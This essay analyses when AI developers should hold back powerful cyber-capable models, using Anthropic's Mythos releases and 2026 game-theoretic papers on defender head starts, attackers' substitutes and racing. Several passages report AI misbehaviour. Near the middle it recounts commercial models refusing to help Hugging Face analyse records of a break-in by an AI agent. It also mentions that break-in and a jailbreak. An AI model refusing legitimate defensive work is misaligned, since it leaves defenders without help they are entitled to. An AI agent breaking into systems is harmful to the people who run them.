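Anthropic's customers waited nine weeks for a model as capable as Mythos Preview. By comparison, AT&T waited 17 years after its first trial to offer customers an answering machine, and Kodak waited about two years to sell professional photographers a digital camera. Anthropic could not have expected to keep the technology to itself for long. It had no patent to stop others from training a similar model, and it had said in April that others would soon do so.

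Anthropic's restricted models quickly lose their lead to its own cheaper ones. Mythos 5.1, the model it restricted in September, scored 78.3 percent on a test of finding known security flaws. By early October Anthropic was offering approved security teams Opus 5.5, which scored 81.3 percent on the same test with its safeguards off. Restricting only Mythos 5.1 would have been nearly pointless within five weeks, which may be why Anthropic extended its vetting programme to its whole range of models.

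Anthropic had much less reason to protect its older products than Kodak had to protect film. A customer who switched from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 and used the same number of tokens would pay twice as much. The replacement effect could still apply if Fable 5 needed less than half as many tokens, and Penn told Axios that customers would pay less per task. If a job took 4 million output tokens on Opus 4.8, which cost $100, but only 1.5 million on Fable 5, which cost $75, Anthropic would earn $25 less from that job. But customers would probably bring it more jobs, including some that would otherwise have gone to a competitor, so this seems a weak reason to hold back.

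A firm loses less by waiting if it can sell to selected customers in the meantime, as Kodak did by supplying digital cameras to the government. Anthropic probably earned little from Mythos Preview before June because so much of the use was free. Later partners paid, but Mythos 5 cost no more than Fable 5. If Anthropic had restricted Mythos in order to charge banks and software companies extra for it, we would expect a higher price.

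Anthropic could also keep the delay short because it controls its product after the sale. It runs its models on computers that it controls or rents, so it can sell most of a model's abilities to everyone, block the rest, and change which ones it blocks at any time. Kodak couldn't sell newspapers a camera and prevent its use at weddings. AT&T had similar power through its control of the telephone lines, but it held back the whole answering machine.

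## How long would it pay an AI developer to hold a model back?

A developer gains by holding a model back as long as another week of protection is worth more to it than the sales it would lose that week. Two economic analyses from 2026 suggest that giving defenders a head start of several months can prevent a good deal of damage from hacking. But a developer that pays for little of that damage may want a shorter delay than the public would, especially if it has rivals. The exact length of either delay depends on numbers nobody has measured.

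### The 90-day rule for security flaws

The idea of a timed head start comes from software security. If a researcher announces a flaw as soon as they find it, attackers can use it before the software company has a patch to fix it, but if the researcher says nothing, the company may delay the patch. Arora, Telang and Xu (2008), in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, modelled an organisation that acts in the public interest and decides how long to wait before publishing a flaw. They found that the company typically releases its patch later than would be best for the public, so the organisation should shorten the wait to get the patch released sooner. They also found that a longer wait doesn't always lead to a better patch. The usual wait is now 90 days, according to *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026).

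A patch also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of the program to find the flaw it fixes. *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* (Canann, 2019) concludes that disclosure can be the best policy only when attackers can easily search for unknown flaws. AI is making that search much easier. Landolt and colleagues argue that attackers will then find flaws whether or not anyone discloses them, so defenders can get a head start only by having a better AI model than the attackers.

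### Letting defenders go first

Landolt and colleagues describe a game between an AI developer, a defender and an attacker. The developer moves first. It can release its new model to everyone, keep it from everyone, or give it to the defender some weeks before the attacker gets it.

The defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it, and users then take up to nine weeks to install it. The attacker only has to find the flaw and build a working attack, or work backwards from the patch. Each player can try one step a week, and a better AI model makes the attempt more likely to succeed.

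To estimate those chances, the researchers gave test results for several AI models to GPT-5.1 and had it play five security experts. For Claude Mythos Preview, the average estimate was a 31 percent weekly chance of finding a flaw and a 26 percent weekly chance of building an attack. A step with a 26 percent weekly chance of success takes about four weeks on average (1/0.26). Adding up the steps gives the average times for a single flaw, excluding attacks that start from a patch.

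| AI model used | Defender ships a patch after | Attacker is ready after |
|---|---|---|
| Both use Claude Opus 4.6 | 13 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Both use Mythos Preview | 10 weeks | 7 weeks |
| Defender uses Mythos Preview, attacker uses Opus 4.6 | 10 weeks | 12 weeks |

Giving everyone Mythos Preview would save the attacker five weeks and the defender only three. If only the defender had it, the patch would on average come out before the attack was ready, although the attacker would still often finish first.

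Damage from attacks, the defender's spending on AI, and each week the developer keeps its model from attackers all lower the developer's payoff in this game. In the main example, a week of delay lowers it one-twentieth as much as a week of attacks on completely unpatched systems. The best head start for Mythos Preview was 24 weeks with two flaws to repair and about 12 weeks with one. The 24-week head start made attacks about a fifth less frequent than an immediate public release would.

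Landolt and colleagues then varied the AI's estimates to reflect the disagreement among its five imaginary experts. They drew 150 sets of numbers for each of four upgrades from one AI model to the next. Early access for defenders was the best choice in 80 to 95 percent of draws, and the share was highest for the upgrade to Mythos Preview.

This range shows that the result holds under moderate changes in the estimates, but it is not the probability that early access is the right policy. One AI model played all five experts, so they could easily share the same mistakes. Developers don't publish the cost of delay, so the researchers guessed, choosing a cost at which the best policy in a test case was neither immediate release nor permanent withholding. For Mythos Preview, early access remained best at every cost they examined, but its best length changed, so the case for some head start is much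 stronger than the case for 24 weeks.

Some practical evidence suggests that defenders can use the time. Mozilla used Mythos Preview before any public release to find and fix 271 flaws in its Firefox browser, roughly ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6. But many smaller projects lack a professional security team like Mozilla's.

A more serious limitation is that the attacker in this game can't get a better AI model until the developer releases one. Real attackers might steal the model or use a rival's.

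### Who has a substitute?

Restricting a model delays only the people who can't get something similar elsewhere, a point central to the analysis in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026). A foreign intelligence agency or a large criminal group might steal the model, copy part of its ability through distillation, or buy access through a middleman. A volunteer who maintains a small piece of software may have none of these options.

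Commey assumes that attackers have a constant chance of finding a substitute, at a rate of s per year, and that defenders without access do the same at a rate of d. The average waits are then 1/s and 1/d years. Restriction gives attackers more time with the technology than it gives defenders whenever s is greater than d. In Commey's main example, s is 0.95 and d is 0.70, so attackers wait about 13 months on average and defenders about 17. After a year of restriction, attackers have a 61 percent chance of having a substitute and defenders have a 50 percent chance.

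The developer may still have reasons not to release the model. Skilled attackers may have substitutes, but amateurs often don't, so a public release would give amateurs an ability they couldn't otherwise get. The model might also be much more useful for attack than for defence. And if the developer lets people download it, nobody can take it back.

To see how these considerations balance, Commey compared four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions, ranking them by their benefit to society.

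| Policy | Share of combinations in which it was best |
|---|---|
| Downloadable model with safeguards | 44% |
| Early access for defenders, then a downloadable model | 31% |
| Restricted access throughout | 18% |
| Downloadable model with few safeguards | 7% |

These shares are little help in deciding which policy is right for an actual model. When Commey allowed a wider range of assumptions, the share for permanent restriction rose to 32 percent, and with a narrower range it fell to 8 percent. The comparison is still useful for identifying what a developer would need to find out. Permanent restriction was best in 38 percent of the combinations in the top quarter of the range for misuse by amateurs, but in under 3 percent of those in the bottom quarter. The share varied less with how quickly attackers could get a substitute, only between 25 and 13 percent.

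Restrictions can hinder defenders. In July 2026 the AI platform Hugging Face was investigating a break-in by an AI agent and sent records of the attack to commercial AI models for analysis. Commey recounts that the models refused to help because the records contained real attack commands. The team finished the analysis with GLM 5.2, a downloadable model that it ran on its own computers. A hospital's staff might not know how to do this.

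### Will defenders finish in time?

A head start is useful only if defenders finish their repairs before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. Suppose defenders finish at a rate of m a year and the head start lasts t years. With the same constant-chance assumption, Commey shows that the probability of finishing in time is

m/(m + s) × (1 − e^(−(m + s)t)).

The first part is the chance that defenders would beat attackers if there were no deadline. The second part is the chance that at least one side finishes before the deadline.

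Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public 63 days after announcing Mythos Preview. If defenders need three months on average, so that m is 4, and s is Commey's 0.95, then with no deadline defenders would have an 81 percent chance of beating attackers. There is a 57 percent chance that one side finishes within 63 days, so the chance that defenders finish first within that time is about 46 percent. A head start of six months would raise it to about 74 percent.

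| Defenders' average time | Attackers' average time | 63 days | Six months | No deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 13 months | 46% | 74% | 81% |
| 5 months | 13 months | 33% | 60% | 72% |
| 3 months | 5.5 months | 42% | 62% | 65% |

The second row uses Commey's value for m, 2.5. The third is a guess based on an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute, which judged in July 2026 that the best downloadable models matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Commey warns against treating this lag as the time attackers need. They might need more time because they have to find enough computing power, or less if they can steal a model.

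When the delay is only 63 days, the defenders' speed matters more than the attackers'. Anthropic could therefore have improved the odds by helping its partners repair flaws faster, as well as by waiting longer.

The formula describes one typical repair, so it doesn't show how much of the world's software would be safe or how much damage the repairs would prevent. It also leaves out faulty patches and leaks from the selected defenders. It gives defenders a 7 percent chance of finishing in the first week, which is far too high if they have to find a flaw, write a patch, test it and get people to install it. For that reason, 46 percent is probably an overestimate for a three-month average.

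For Anthropic, another omission has the opposite effect. In the formula, attackers get the model's full ability on the day of the public release, but Fable 5 passed most security questions to a weaker model. As long as those safeguards held, the partners' head start continued after the 63 days.

### When would a developer release too early?

What is best for society may not be best for the developer. Commey writes a private developer's payoff as

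profit − χ × harm,

where χ is the share of the harm that the developer bears, for example through lawsuits or lost customers. Society also has to count the rest of the harm, as well as the benefits that customers get from using the model.

Suppose defenders would prevent $1 billion of damage by finishing in time, and each year of delay costs the developer $500 million in profit. Use 4 for m and 0.95 for s again. Each extra day of delay adds less protection than the day before, because one side is more likely to have finished already. The developer should stop waiting when

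χ × $1 billion × m × e^(−(m + s)t) = $500 million.

If the developer bore all the damage, it would wait 153 days. If it bore a quarter, it would wait 51 days, and if it bore less than an eighth, it would release the model at once.

The public might not want to wait 153 days either, because delay also hurts customers. Suppose they lose $1.5 billion a year in benefits beyond what they would have paid. The total cost of delay is then $2 billion a year, and the best delay for society is 51 days. The developer would choose the same delay if it bore a quarter of the damage, because it bears a quarter of the cost of delay. In this example, a developer releases its model too early if its share of the damage is smaller than its share of the cost of delay, and too late if it is larger.

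Competition makes an early release more likely. Some of the profit a developer loses by waiting goes to its rivals, so it is a loss to the developer but not to society. If half of the $500 million went to rivals, the best delay for society would rise to 61 days, but the developer would still prefer 51.

A developer's share of the damage is probably small, because most victims of hacking are not its customers and would struggle to prove that its model was responsible. But it can also lose sales, as Anthropic did for 19 days when the US government reacted to a jailbreak that the company considered minor. Landolt and colleagues accept that a developer may choose a shorter delay than is best for society. In their game, the developer counts all the defender's losses as its own, so a real company would probably want a delay of less than 24 weeks.

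A developer may also restrict a model for too long. Commey points out that restricted access can protect subscription income, bring in customer data and make customers more dependent on the company, even if it gives defenders no head start. These incentives matter mainly when a company is choosing between running a model on its own computers and letting people download it. Anthropic could sell subscriptions to Fable 5 while keeping the model on its own computers, so they gave it little reason to delay the launch.

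In both analyses, the developer fixes the release date in advance. In practice, it can learn about misuse and improve its safeguards while it waits, and this option value would justify a somewhat longer delay.

### Waiting while rivals race

The mismatch between private and public interests can be much larger when a mistake could harm everyone. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) studies how fast companies develop AI, rather than when they release a finished model. Each company keeps the commercial gain from being faster but bears only part of the extra danger. In Gan's main scenario, three racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under a common limit on the share of computing power spent on research, they would take 69 months.

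Gan chose the limit that would be best for the three companies together, ignoring everyone else's losses, so even selfish companies would prefer it to a race if it bound them all. If only one company slowed down, the others would slow down only partly, and the risk would fall much less. The 18 months is an assumption from an existing scenario, and Gan set the strength of competition to match it, so the comparison with 69 months is an illustration rather than a forecast.

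Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a bleaker conclusion about deployment. Tan considers two rivals racing to deploy an AI that can do all human mental work. The first to succeed takes everything, but if the AI goes wrong, both suffer equally, whichever deployed it.

Suppose deployment costs $10 billion and has an 80 percent chance of being safe, and a disaster would cost each rival $1 trillion. Given the risk of disaster, deployment is worthwhile on average only if a safe AI is worth more than $262.5 billion to the winner. But a company that expects its rival to deploy if it doesn't will deploy first for anything above $12.5 billion, since it faces the same risk of disaster either way. Doubling the cost of a disaster would raise the first threshold to $512.5 billion and leave the second unchanged.

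Tan's result depends on the rival being able to deploy an equally dangerous AI just as soon. If one company's delay gave both companies more time to make the technology safe, the risk of a worse disaster would be a reason to wait. The winner-takes-all assumption is also a poor fit for the restricted models of 2026, since Anthropic's cheaper models caught up with one of them within weeks.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can watch each other and change speed at any time. The danger depends on how far the more advanced company has got ahead of safety research. When the danger is low, both companies race. When it is high, they can hold back without a government forcing them to, because each knows the other would also suffer from a disaster. In between, they may race or hold back, depending on what each expects the other to do.

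Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when companies can hide their progress until they deploy it, because a company that abandons restraint can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. Keeping a strong model secret may therefore make rivals less willing to slow down, even if it protects the public from misuse. A company can partly avoid this problem by announcing a model without releasing it, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview six weeks after its staff began using it.
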